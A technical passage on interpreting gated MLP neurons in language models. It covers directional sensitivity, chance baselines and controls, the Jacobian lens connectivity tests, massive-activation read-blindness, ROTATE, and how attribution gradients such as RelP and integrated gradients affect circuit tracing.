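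Among inputs x of a fixed length, a bilinear neuron with perpendicular unit weights activates most when x points along g + u, and its gradient there points the same way. The example neuron's gradient has a cosine of 0.96 with this direction at readings of 2 and 3, but only 0.71 at readings of 2 and 0, so the effective encoder describes the neuron best when the neuron fires strongly. g + u lies midway between g and u only if they have similar lengths. Since the length of u is arbitrary, scaling both vectors to length 1 before adding them is safer.

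### Which directions to test

The most direct choice of d is an earlier neuron's output weights, because the neuron can write only along that line. The sign of the connection is hard to interpret without the sign of the earlier neuron's activation. In Gemma models, the calculation also has to multiply the output weights by the learned scales of the normalisation after the MLP.

For each feature, a sparse autoencoder has an encoder vector, which detects the feature, and a decoder vector, which the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction of the stream. The decoder is the right choice for d. Using the encoder would measure whether the neuron and the autoencoder detect the same thing, and the result can differ because an encoder must also avoid responding to other features.

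A token also has more than one possible direction. The model writes the token's embedding to the stream at the start, and the final stream must match the token's unembedding vector for the model to predict that token. Neither direction necessarily represents the token in the middle layers, where models may encode the same concept differently.

Finally, d can be a steering vector. In Adila and colleagues' first-order formula for steering, each neuron changes the MLP's output by the product of its directional sensitivity, the size of the shift, and its output weights. Steering vectors are often large, so the formula gives only the initial slope of the response.

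In all four cases, directional sensitivity covers only the direct path through the residual stream. If d lies several layers upstream, it can also affect the neuron indirectly through the attention and MLP layers in between.

### What would chance produce?

In a space with n dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/√n, which is 0.016 at a width of 4,096. Searching for the best match raises this baseline. Among 10,000 random weight vectors, the largest absolute cosine with a given direction is about 0.06, so a top match of that size is not evidence of a connection. Searching over inputs also raises the baseline, because a gated neuron's gradient can turn within the plane of its gate and up weight vectors, g and u. The largest cosine the gradient could reach with the upstream direction d is the length of d's projection onto that plane, which is typically √(2/n), or 0.022,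 for a random direction.

These figures apply when all directions are equally likely, but a model writes in some directions more than others. Suppose that earlier components write only within a 256-dimensional part of the stream and that g lies in the same part. The typical cosine between g and a direction they write is then 1/√256, or about 0.063, even if the directions are otherwise random. That is four times the baseline for the full space. A set of directions can therefore look well connected just because it lies where the network does most of its reading and writing.

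Good control directions are concentrated in the same part of the stream as the directions under test. Random vectors with the same covariance meet this condition, and so do real directions of another kind, such as the output weights of neurons in the same layer. Randomly rotating the whole set of tested directions preserves the angles between them, so it tests whether those angles explain the result. But the rotation also moves the directions away from that part of the stream, so it does not replace a covariance-matched control.

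Interventions need matched controls too. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) examines a direction in layer 10 of Phi-2, a model with ungated neurons. Removing the residual stream's component along that direction allows neurons it had suppressed to fire. But removal also reduces the stream's norm, so normalisation scales up the remaining components, and this alone might explain the effect.

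The control moves the component onto another direction without changing its size:

x' = x − (x·m)m + (x·m)c

where m is the original direction and c the replacement. With a random c, the neurons fired as if the component were gone, although the stream's size was nearly unchanged. With the corresponding direction from layer 18 as c, firing stayed at its baseline. The neurons were therefore responding to the direction and not to the size of the stream. In a variant with a shuffled direction, the model's predictions changed more than after removal (a divergence of 0.95 compared with 0.52), because writing in a wrong direction adds an error of its own.

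### From scores to a count of connected neurons

To count the neurons connected to a direction, researchers must choose a threshold score. One common choice is the 99.9th percentile of the absolute cosine for random directions, which is about 0.051 at a width of 4,096. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, about 10 would exceed this threshold by chance. If a gated neuron counts as connected when the score for either g or u exceeds the threshold, the expected number doubles to about 20. A fair comparison between gated and ungated models has to correct for this doubling.

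The count also depends on how a match is defined. Shabalin and Piotrowski wanted to know whether features and neurons were effectively the same, so they used a much stricter threshold. They studied transcoders, networks that learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output using only a few active features at a time. A feature matched a neuron if its encoder had a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7 with one of the neuron's effective encoders and its decoder had a similar cosine with the neuron's output weights. Across 13 public transcoders, the matched features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for about half or more of all feature activations in late layers.

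In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of neurons with at least one matching feature rose from 78% to 93% as the dictionary grew from 32,000 to 256,000 features. A cosine of 0.7 is far beyond chance, so these matches are real, but their number depends on how many features are in the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared each transcoder's derivatives with those of the MLP and found that the agreement came mostly from the matched features. A feature can therefore help reconstruct a layer's output without reflecting how that layer responds to changes in its input.

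Correlated directions make counts harder to interpret. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) points out that the token directions in the next study can overlap. A neuron that reads the direction for "ocean" may therefore also be counted as a reader of "sea", although there is only one connection.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses these measures to study the company's Claude models. It reports that Claude holds a small set of concepts in a form that many parts of the network can use, and that the network's weights connect to these concepts unusually widely.

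They find the concepts with a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For layer ℓ, it computes the average derivative

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t') / ∂h_ℓ(t)

where h_ℓ(t) is the residual stream at token position t and h_final(t') is the stream near the end of the network at the same position or a later one. The average covers positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's vector with a small change in the stream estimates how much that change would raise the token's score, now or later in the text, averaged over contexts.

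Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all sums, with non-negative weights, of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gives coherent readings from about 38% to 92% of the network's depth, a range they call the workspace. Even there, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the stream.

They tested whether MLP layers read these directions more than others in three ways:

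- **MLP gain** is the length of the next MLP's output when its input is the direction alone, divided by the median length for random directions.
- **Breadth** uses the cosines between each neuron's weights and a pool of candidate directions, and records which kind of direction gives the neuron its best match.
- **Tail energy** adds up a direction's squared cosines with all neurons above the 99.9th-percentile threshold, then divides the total by the same sum for random directions.

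Some of the tests used sparse autoencoder features instead of J-lens vectors. These features were sorted into six groups by the kurtosis of their J-lens scores, which is high when a few tokens' scores are far from the rest.

| Test | Directions in or near the J-space | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| MLP gain | about 10 at its highest | about 1 for output weights of neurons in the preceding layer |
| Breadth, six groups of features | up to 42% of neurons match the highest-kurtosis group best | 6% for the lowest group, 17% by chance |
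| Breadth, J-lens vectors and neuron directions | 60–65% of neurons match a J-lens vector best | 50% by chance |
| Tail energy | well above 1 | about 1 for neuron directions |

The results were strongest in the early workspace layers for neurons' input weights and in the late workspace layers for their output weights, which show what neurons write. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that many components read from the workspace as soon as it forms, while most writing to it happens later, as the model prepares its output.

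The 42% is more striking than the 60–65%, which is only moderately above chance. Both figures depend on how widely the candidate directions spread out, because a more varied set is more likely to contain a neuron's best match. Before the workspace layers, J-lens vectors made up only about 15% of the best matches. They lie in a small subspace there, which probably explains much of the low figure. Gurnee and colleagues used randomly rotated J-lens vectors as a control in a related test on attention heads, and the same control would be useful in the breadth test for MLP neurons.

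### Is some of the connection built in?

A J-lens vector is itself an average of gradients, and those gradients pass back through the MLP that the tests then examine. Suppose that v' is a token's gradient just after an MLP. Leaving out attention, its gradient just before the MLP is

v = v' + Σᵢ (wᵢ·v') ∇ₕaᵢ

where the sum runs over the neurons and ∇ₕaᵢ is the gradient of neuron i's activation with respect to the stream. Each neuron thus adds its own gate and up weights to the token's vector, in proportion to how strongly it promotes or suppresses that token. A neuron that promotes "water" will tend to have an above-chance cosine with the J-lens vector for "water" at the layer before it, even if no earlier component writes in that direction.

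Even a small effect of this kind can matter. If one neuron's weights make up a tenth of a J-lens vector's length, the cosine between them is about 0.1, more than six times the typical chance value at a width of 4,096. Nobody has yet measured how much of the reported connection arises this way. One way to measure it would be to compare the MLP's input weights with J-lens vectors computed just after that MLP, because the gradients for those vectors don't pass through the MLP.

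The results for sparse autoencoder features are stronger evidence, because those features do not come from gradients and the J-lens only determines which group they belong to. Their breadth scores rose steadily with kurtosis, which would be hard to explain if the connection came entirely from how J-lens vectors are built. The results for earlier neurons' output weights also avoid the problem, since a gradient taken at layer ℓ doesn't pass back through earlier layers.

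### What the tests leave out if the neurons are gated

Gurnee and colleagues' connection measures use a single set of input weights per neuron, without separating gate weights from up weights. Their definitions don't include the activation derivative or gate-up alignment. Cosines with one set of weights can't show whether a neuron with two sets would respond, because the routes through the gate and up weights may be closed or may cancel each other.

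Measuring MLP gain involves running the whole layer, including any gates, but on an artificial input that contains only d. In a bilinear layer, each neuron's activation is then (g·d)(u·d).

In a gated model, a neuron's activation grows with the square of the readings, so a direction produces a gain of 10 when its readings are only about 3.2 times larger. Gains measured in a gated model therefore can't be compared with gains from a model with ordinary neurons.

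More seriously, the test misses neurons that read d through only one set of weights. If d equals g and is perpendicular to u, the up reading is zero and so is the activation. Yet the example neuron's directional sensitivity to d is 3.27 when the gate reading is 2 and the up reading is 3. Most neurons in the models that Gerstner and Schütze examined have nearly perpendicular gate and up weights, so this case is probably common. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their gain is an approximation and that the true value may depend on what else is in the stream.

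A version based on derivatives would avoid both problems. A small step along d changes the MLP's output by the sum of the neurons' output weights, each multiplied by that neuron's directional sensitivity. Dividing the length of this sum by its root-mean-square length over random directions gives the gain at a real input, and researchers could average this gain over a dataset. Jaca and colleagues already calculate the denominator, since it is the square root of the average expansion they measured in each MLP.

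There is some evidence that the original result holds in a gated model. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post about a variant of the method, reports the same gain test on Qwen3.6-27B, which has gated neurons. The later workspace layers amplified J-lens directions much more than a standard neuron direction. The test used the same artificial inputs as the original, so the limits of those inputs apply here too.

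The J-lens may not work equally well in every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares it with the logit lens, a simpler method that applies the unembedding directly to the residual stream. The J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers, whether its average covered 30 sequences or 150. GPT-2 is small and old, so this result is weak evidence about Claude, but it suggests that J-lens vectors need checking in each new model before anyone counts their connections.

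Anthropic also invited Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, to review the work publicly. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda finds the evidence for a shared space of intermediate concepts overwhelming and reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda is less convinced by some of the finer claims about the space's structure, the part of the work that includes the connectivity tests. Nanda finds these claims largely plausible but thinks they may have other explanations or may not hold in other models. Nanda also notes that a concept used by only one later component need not use a shared direction. Broad connection would then be a property of widely used concepts, and a neuron could depend heavily on a direction that isn't broadly connected.

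### Coordinates that later layers read weakly

The same tools can identify directions that neurons mostly ignore. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) used them to study why massive activations survive from layer to layer when any later layer could cancel them. The directions they studied are single coordinates of the residual stream, a natural choice because massive activations occur in a few fixed coordinates. They counted a coordinate as massive if its size ever exceeded five times the median.

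For a weight matrix A with input width n, let G = AᵀA. The diagonal entry G_kk is the total squared weight with which A reads coordinate k, and tr(G) is the sum of all such entries. The read-blindness score is

1 / (1 + n·G_kk / tr(G))

A coordinate that A reads with average strength scores 0.5, and one that A does not read scores 1. If A contains both the gate and up weights, G_kk is the sum over neurons of (g·d)² + (u·d)², the same combination that gives a bilinear neuron's root-mean-square response to random inputs.

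Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took each coordinate's highest score in any layer and reported the median for the massive coordinates, with one joint result for the gate and up weights. The last column below converts this score back into a squared weight:

| Model | Massive coordinates | Gate and up score | Squared weight relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 135M | 10 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Llama 1.28B | 10 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
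| Llama 2.56B | 5 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 7 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Nearly every massive coordinate scored higher than nearly every other coordinate, so the pattern is very consistent. But "blindness" overstates it, because even in the layer that reads a typical massive coordinate least, the MLP's weights on it are about 72% to 83% of the usual size. The reduction was greater in the value weights of attention layers, which scored between 0.70 and 0.78. Output weights showed no such reduction (the MLP's scored 0.49 in all four models), so the layers can still write to these coordinates normally.

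A direction with a low reading score can still contribute a large part of a neuron's gate or up reading. Massive coordinates carried more signal than others even after normalisation, so they can do this even though the neuron's weights on them are smaller.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also trained a version of the 1.28-billion-parameter model with fixed, orthogonal gate and up weights, which read every coordinate equally. Perplexity improved from 14.21 to 13.67. Across their experiments, forcing one set of weights to read the massive coordinates led other components to compensate, and massive activations persisted. Massive activations therefore don't require the MLP to read those coordinates weakly.

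### Starting from the neuron

The methods above start with a direction and look for neurons that read it. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, which starts with a neuron and looks for the directions that make up its weights. ROTATE needs no text. It treats the neuron's gate weights, up weights (which the paper calls "in" weights) and output weights as three separate vectors.

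Multiplying one of these vectors by the unembedding matrix gives a score for each token, which is a virtual weight between the neuron and that token's direction. If the vector mixes several concepts, the scores tend to look like random noise. ROTATE searches for nearby vectors whose scores have high kurtosis, so that a few tokens stand out. For gate weights g, it rotates g into a vector v that minimises

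−λ·log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(g, v)

The first part rewards a sharp set of tokens, the last part keeps v close to g, and λ sets the balance between them. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vector a vocabulary channel. After finding one, the method masks its main tokens and searches again, 50 times in total.

To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write texts that did or did not fit the description. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more. They used 100 random neurons from each of two layers in two models:

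| Model and layer | ROTATE | Best sparse autoencoder baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

These results are good for a method that finds its channels without running the model. Still, many channels fail to predict what activates the neuron, especially in Gemma, possibly because unembedding directions don't represent concepts equally well in every layer. Avrahamy and colleagues chose their layers partly to limit this problem, and J-lens vectors might reduce it further.

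Another possible reason is that these tests used only the gate weights on the input side. Avrahamy and colleagues chose them because the gate's output is mostly positive, which simplifies the analysis. They note that ROTATE works equally well on up weights. But a concept that opens the gate can still leave the neuron's activation near zero if the up reading is small, or make it strongly negative if the up reading is negative. A test for higher activations would count both as failures.

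The same choice affects their ablations, which remove a unit-length channel v from the neuron's gate weights by replacing g with g − (g·v)v. Avrahamy and colleagues found that this selectively suppressed the neuron's response to the matching texts. In a gated neuron, however, it removes only the sensitivity to v that comes through the gate. The remaining sensitivity is φ(g·x)(u·v), where g is now the new gate weights. This can be substantial in a neuron that uses both sets of weights to detect the same concept, such as Gerstner and Schütze's "there" neuron. Removing the neuron's response to v completely requires removing v from the up weights as well.

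## Which gradient should be used to trace connections between neurons?

Circuit tracing uses attribution to estimate where a neuron's activation came from. Researchers treat the attributions of earlier neurons as the strengths of connections, or edges, between neurons. Many researchers alter the derivative before multiplying it by the earlier neuron's activation. For the example neuron, the altered and unaltered derivatives give total attributions that differ by more than a factor of two.

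### The strength of an edge

Suppose an earlier neuron has activation b and output weights wₛ, so that it writes bwₛ to the residual stream. If the learned scales and r are 1, the true gradient gives its edge to a gated neuron as

b[φ'(g·x)(u·x)(g·wₛ) + φ(g·x)(u·wₛ)]

Suppose b is 4 and wₛ has a dot product of 0.25 with both g and u. The earlier neuron then supplies 1 of the example neuron's 2 units of gate reading and 1 of its 3 units of up reading. Its edge is 3.272 + 1.762 = 5.03, which is 95% of the activation of 5.285. The same calculation assigns 6.80 to the rest of the input, so the total is 11.83, more than twice the activation.

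This total holds r constant, as tracing methods usually do to stop the contributions from cancelling. The surplus comes from the neuron's own formula.

### RelP and the half rule

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced relevance patching, which replaces the true gradient with one that keeps the total attribution equal to the output. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that divide a network's output among the inputs of each layer in turn. RelP doesn't change the forward pass, so the model makes the same predictions. In the backward pass, it treats the denominator of the normalisation, the attention weights that set how much each token draws from the others, and part of the activation function as constants.

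For SiLU, which is zσ(z), the sigmoid factor σ(z) is treated as constant. At a gate reading of 2, this factor is 0.881, so the example neuron becomes 0.881(g·x)(u·x). Its gradient is 2.642g + 1.762u. Multiplying each coefficient by its reading and adding the results gives 2.642 × 2 + 1.762 × 3 = 10.57, exactly twice the activation.

The factor of two arises because doubling the input now doubles both readings and quadruples the activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, explain it with Euler's theorem. If a function scales with the k-th power of its input, the input times the gradient equals k times the function, and here k is 2. RelP therefore applies the half rule, which halves the gradient through the product and brings the total back to 5.285. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) writes this rule as half of the product plus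 a frozen copy of the other half, which leaves the value unchanged and halves the derivative.

| Rule | What it freezes | Gate-route weight | Up-route weight | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | Nothing | 3.272 | 1.762 | 11.83 |
| Frozen sigmoid | σ(2) | 2.642 | 1.762 | 10.57 |
| RelP | σ(2), then halves | 1.321 | 0.881 | 5.285 |
| Detached Jacobian | SiLU(2) | 0 | 1.762 | 5.285 |

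### Why researchers want the total to match

An attribution method satisfies conservation, or completeness, if the attributions of each layer's inputs add up to the same total as the attributions of its outputs. Each attribution is then a share of the model's output.

Without the half rule, each gated MLP that a path passes through doubles the path's score. Passing through three of them would multiply the score by eight relative to a path that bypasses them, making early neurons seem more important than they are. However, halving doesn't change the ranking of direct edges into a single neuron, because it halves all their scores.

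The half rule also requires the product to scale with the square of the input, which isn't true of every gated neuron. For example, gpt-oss adds 1 to the up reading. With a gate reading of 2 and an up reading of 3, the activation is 7.74, but the half rule accounts for only 6.77. The remaining 0.97 would have to be attributed to the added constant.

More fundamentally, conservation doesn't determine how to divide the credit. We could give any fraction t of the activation to the gate reading and 1 − t to the up reading, and the total would still be 5.285. RelP always uses t = ½. This is reasonable because setting either reading to zero removes the whole activation, which gives no reason to credit one more than the other. The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint payoff in game theory, also gives each reading half. But the equal split is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't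 describe how the neuron responds.

### What the altered gradient no longer measures

A step of 0.01 along g raises the example activation by 0.033, while RelP's gradient predicts a rise of 0.013. At this input, RelP shrinks the gradient's length from 3.72 to 1.59 but hardly changes its direction (the cosine between RelP's gradient and the true gradient is 0.996).

RelP's gate-route weight also has the opposite sign to the true gradient whenever the gate reading is below −1.28, where SiLU slopes downward. For example, with a gate reading of −2 and an up reading of 3, the activation is −0.715. The true gate-route weight is −0.272 and RelP's is 0.179, so RelP has the wrong sign for a small step along g but the right sign for attribution. Removing the gate reading would raise the activation to zero, so the gate's contribution was negative. Multiplying the reading by RelP's weight gives −0.358,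 while using the true gradient gives 0.545.

Removing an earlier component is a large change, and no fixed gradient predicts every such change correctly. For the example neuron, with readings of 2 and 3:

| What the component supplied | Actual fall when removed | True gradient | Frozen sigmoid | RelP | Detached Jacobian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole gate reading | 5.285 | 6.545 | 5.285 | 2.642 | 0 |
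| 2 units of up reading | 3.523 | 3.523 | 3.523 | 1.762 | 3.523 |
| 1 unit of each reading | 3.823 | 5.034 | 4.404 | 2.202 | 1.762 |
| Both whole readings | 5.285 | 11.829 | 10.570 | 5.285 | 5.285 |

RelP is exact only in the last row. When one component supplies the whole gate reading, RelP assigns it half of the activation, although the neuron would write nothing without it. Freezing the sigmoid without halving predicts the effects of these removals best overall, though not in the last row, but its scores add up to twice the activation. Conserved scores, which add up to the activation itself, are therefore not a reliable way to predict what removing one neuron would do.

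### The detached Jacobian

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) instead aimed to write a model's whole computation on one text as a set of matrices, one per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results should reproduce the model's output vector. The ordinary Jacobian doesn't do this, so Golden froze the nonlinear parts of the normalisation, attention and MLP layers to get what the paper calls a detached Jacobian.

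In its equation for SwiGLU, Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* freezes the entire output of SiLU, which leaves only the up route, although the paper introduces the idea by freezing just the sigmoid inside SiLU, as RelP does. The totals confirm this reading, because freezing just the sigmoid would double the output of every gated MLP and the reconstruction would fail. The later version of the paper reports reconstruction errors below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic for models including Qwen 3 14B.

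That accuracy is a strong check on the code, but many different matrices map a given input to a given output. Golden acknowledges that the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the exact input it was computed for and would be extremely different a short distance away. A pilot test suggests that the matrices are meaningful. Golden computed them for the phrase "The Golden Gate" and blended their output into a middle layer while models continued other sentences. All three published continuations mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

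Freezing the whole gate is a poor choice for tracing connections between neurons, because a neuron that influences another only by opening the other's gate gets an edge of exactly zero. Most gated neurons have nearly perpendicular gate and up weights, so the method could miss many such connections.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients average the true derivative over many points between a baseline and the actual input. Starting from zero, the example neuron's readings grow together from (0, 0) to (2, 3). Multiplying the average gradient by the input gives 5.285, the total change in the neuron's output, because it adds up the changes along the whole path. About 2.94 of this comes through the gate route and 2.34 through the up route, compared with 2.64 each for RelP.

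In practice, researchers approximate the average with a fixed number of steps, each requiring its own backward pass. Arora and colleagues' formula evaluates the gradient at the end of each step. On the example neuron, one step would give 11.83, the same as the true gradient, and ten steps would give 5.88, 11% too high. Evaluating at the middle of each of the ten steps would give 5.28.

Researchers also have to decide what to move along the path. Arora and colleagues describe three versions for internal neurons:

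- **IG-activations** moves the neuron's own activation from its baseline to its actual value and leaves the input text alone. With enough steps, its formula gives the exact effect of replacing that one activation.
- **IG-inputs** moves the token embeddings, averages the gradients with respect to the neuron, and multiplies by the total change in its activation.
- **Conductance** also moves the embeddings, but multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step.

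IG-inputs approximates conductance well only if the activation grows evenly along the path, and in gated neurons it often doesn't. Halfway along its path from zero, the example neuron has reached only 21% of its final activation, so IG-inputs gives too much weight to gradients from the early part of the path.

### Does RelP find the right neurons?

The first evidence for RelP came from a task in which a model reads about two people and must name the one who receives something. Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts and compared quick estimates of each component's effect with the results of activation patching. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the estimates from ordinary gradients had a correlation of 0.006 with the patching results, and those from RelP had a correlation of 0.956.

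GPT-2 has no gated neurons, so the half rule can't explain this difference. Jafari and colleagues also found that RelP did better in Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which are gated.

Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual gated neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sets of sentences that test whether a verb agrees with its subject, such as "The parents" followed by "are". They paired each sentence with a version in which the subject's number was changed. For each set, they used 300 pairs to score the neurons and 40 new pairs to test the resulting circuit. They measured the difference between the model's scores (logits) for the correct and incorrect verb forms.

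To test a circuit, they replaced the activations of all the other neurons with their averages over a dataset. Let m(M) be the average logit difference in the full model, m(C) the difference when only the circuit works normally, and m(∅) the difference when every candidate neuron has its average activation. Then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Completeness has the same formula, but with the circuit's neurons averaged and the rest left working. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because it produces the full behaviour by itself and the rest of the model produces none of it without the circuit. For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the full model and 0 with everything averaged, a circuit that produces 3.8 by itself and leaves 0.2 when averaged has a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.05.

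With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. That is a tiny fraction of the total, since Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons at each token position and the study counts a neuron separately at each position. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to score as well, even with ten backward passes instead of RelP's one. With RelP, neurons also did as well as features from sparse autoencoders, although RelP didn't improve the results for autoencoders trained on the residual stream.

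The choice of components mattered even more than the choice of gradient. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of entries in the MLP's output vector. Earlier comparisons often treated those entries as the neurons, which made neurons look like a worse basis for circuits than they are.

These results are good evidence that a few neurons control agreement on such sentences, but setting the other neurons to their average activations makes the task easier. The sentences follow templates, so the averages still carry everything the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next. The attention layers also keep working. The 200 neurons therefore only have to supply the information that varies between sentences, mainly the subject's number. RelP still did better than integrated gradients when Arora and colleagues set the other neurons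 to zero instead, but that test used the same templates.

The argument for the half rule also doesn't fully apply to this test. Conservation holds when the researcher multiplies the gradient by the full activation, but with paired sentences, Arora and colleagues multiplied it by the difference between the two activations. If the example neuron's readings were 1 and 2 on the second sentence, its activation would differ by 3.82, but RelP would account for 2.20. So conservation alone can't explain RelP's success on paired data. The test compared RelP as a whole with integrated gradients, so it doesn't show how much the halving helped.

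RelP again needed fewer neurons when the comparison was repeated without the second sentence, using the full activation. This version fits the theory better and is more useful in practice, since most texts have no matching text to compare against.

RelP compares less favourably with ordinary gradients on a public benchmark for finding circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers in Llama 3.1. The benchmark scores how far each circuit's faithfulness is from 1 across many circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. RelP averaged 0.08, the same as a method that uses ordinary gradients, although Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best-performing method. Integrated gradients scored 0.10 and random selection 0.74. The ordinary gradient was better than RelP on two of the five tasks, worse on two and equal on one. RelP's advantage therefore seems to depend on the model and on the size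 of the components, and it isn't a reason to discard the ordinary gradient everywhere.

### How much does the method change the ranking?

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) compared several scoring methods on subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B. Pythia's GELU neurons are ungated, so the half rule doesn't apply and the comparison tests only the other choices.

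| Choice compared | Overlap in top 50 | Overlap in top 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation or difference between paired sentences | 50 | 944 |
| Blocking or allowing gradients through later MLPs | 42 | 356 |
| RelP or integrated gradients with 8 steps | 44 | not given |

The method barely affects which neurons rank as strongest, but the longer list depends heavily on whether gradients may pass through later MLPs. Claims about the top 20 neurons are therefore much safer than claims about which neurons belong to a circuit of a thousand.

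Yao and colleagues then tested a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. They had found most of the candidates with RelP and added a few by other methods. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Replacing them with activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number moved the preference 83% of the way to that sentence's value.

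The circuit also worked outside the templates. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, the two figures were 73% and 82%. The Llama result still needs this kind of test, though this one used sentences with similar structures and a small, ungated model.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose an earlier neuron contributes 3 directly to a later neuron, and also excites an intermediate neuron that contributes −2 to the later one. The earlier neuron's direct effect is 3 and its total effect is 1.

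Researchers choose between the two by blocking or allowing gradients through the intermediate MLPs. Even the "direct" gradient can usually move between tokens through attention layers, with their attention weights frozen.

Direct effects are the better choice for a graph of connections. When one neuron affects another through an intermediate neuron, the graph already has an edge from the first neuron to the intermediate one and another from the intermediate one to the last. A total effect would count that route again in the edge from the first neuron to the last. If every edge used total effects, the edges into a neuron would no longer add up to its activation, even with the half rule.

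It is less clear whether to rank neurons by direct or total effects. Yao and colleagues point out that direct effects understate the importance of a neuron whose signal later MLPs must process, while total effects can count the same result twice, once for each of two neurons in a chain. They used direct effects, but their main findings held with both.

### How well did the edges hold up?

Arora and colleagues tested edges in Llama 3.1 8B by taking the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and calculating an edge for each possible pair. They then converted each edge into a share of the model's output:

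flow = (edge / target neuron's activation) × target neuron's attribution

If an edge of 2.2 leads to a neuron with an activation of 5.285 and an attribution of 0.6, its flow is 2.2 / 5.285 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25. Dividing by the activation also removes the arbitrary scale of the target's up weights, so flows into different neurons can be compared.

They compared RelP with direct effects, RelP with total effects, and integrated gradients with ten steps. They ranked the edges by size, kept some percentage of them, and dropped any neuron left without incoming or outgoing edges. RelP with direct effects performed best, with faithfulness above 80%.

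According to the paper, this took about 10⁵ edges, or 10% of the candidates, but these two figures are inconsistent. A thousand neurons form about 500,000 pairs, which matches the paper's upper limit of 5 × 10⁵, and 10⁵ is 20% of that. Excluding pairs that can't have an edge, such as two neurons in the same layer, would make the percentage larger. If 10% is right, the circuit had at most 50,000 edges, which the paper may have rounded to the nearest power of ten.

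In both cases, the circuit kept between 50 and 100 edges per candidate neuron. These circuits are sparse in neurons but not in the connections between them, at least at this level of faithfulness.

The test also provides little evidence about any single edge. Arora and colleagues write that they evaluated edges by the same procedure as neurons, but their formula for that procedure replaces neuron activations, not the signals that pass along individual edges. If they followed the formula, deleting an edge changed the result only when it removed a neuron from the circuit. A circuit could then score well even if many of its edges had the wrong strength or sign.

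A more direct test would change the earlier neuron, hold the neurons in intermediate layers at their original activations, and record what happens to the later neuron. Yao and colleagues did something similar for connections between neurons and attention heads. They replaced a neuron's activation and measured the effect on the verb, then repeated this while blocking the change from passing through a particular head. The part of the effect that disappeared had passed through that head. Testing edges this way takes much more computation than calculating gradients, but a random sample of edges would be enough to estimate how often the gradient is right.

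### A circuit for state capitals

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For this question, they used RelP to identify 257 neurons. They then chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital.

They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the groups' supposed roles. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of the 50 questions in a set, changing a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

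These interventions show that the chosen neurons affect the answer, which is the main requirement for a tracing method. They don't test the edges, and selecting 23 of 257 neurons and setting a separate factor for each group made it somewhat easier to find the expected result.

### Describing neurons by where their input came from

The same derivative can trace a neuron's activation back to the words of a text. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it in *ADAG* to describe neurons automatically. They multiply each token's embedding by the RelP gradient of the neuron's activation. The products, one per token, are the neuron's input attribution on that text. They also calculate how much the neuron contributes to the scores of possible next tokens, and group neurons that have similar input attributions and similar contributions.

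Describing a neuron by the words on which it fires most strongly, as researchers usually do, can be misleading because attention may have brought the relevant information from much earlier in the text. In a sample of 128 neurons per layer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for strong activations only in the first three layers.

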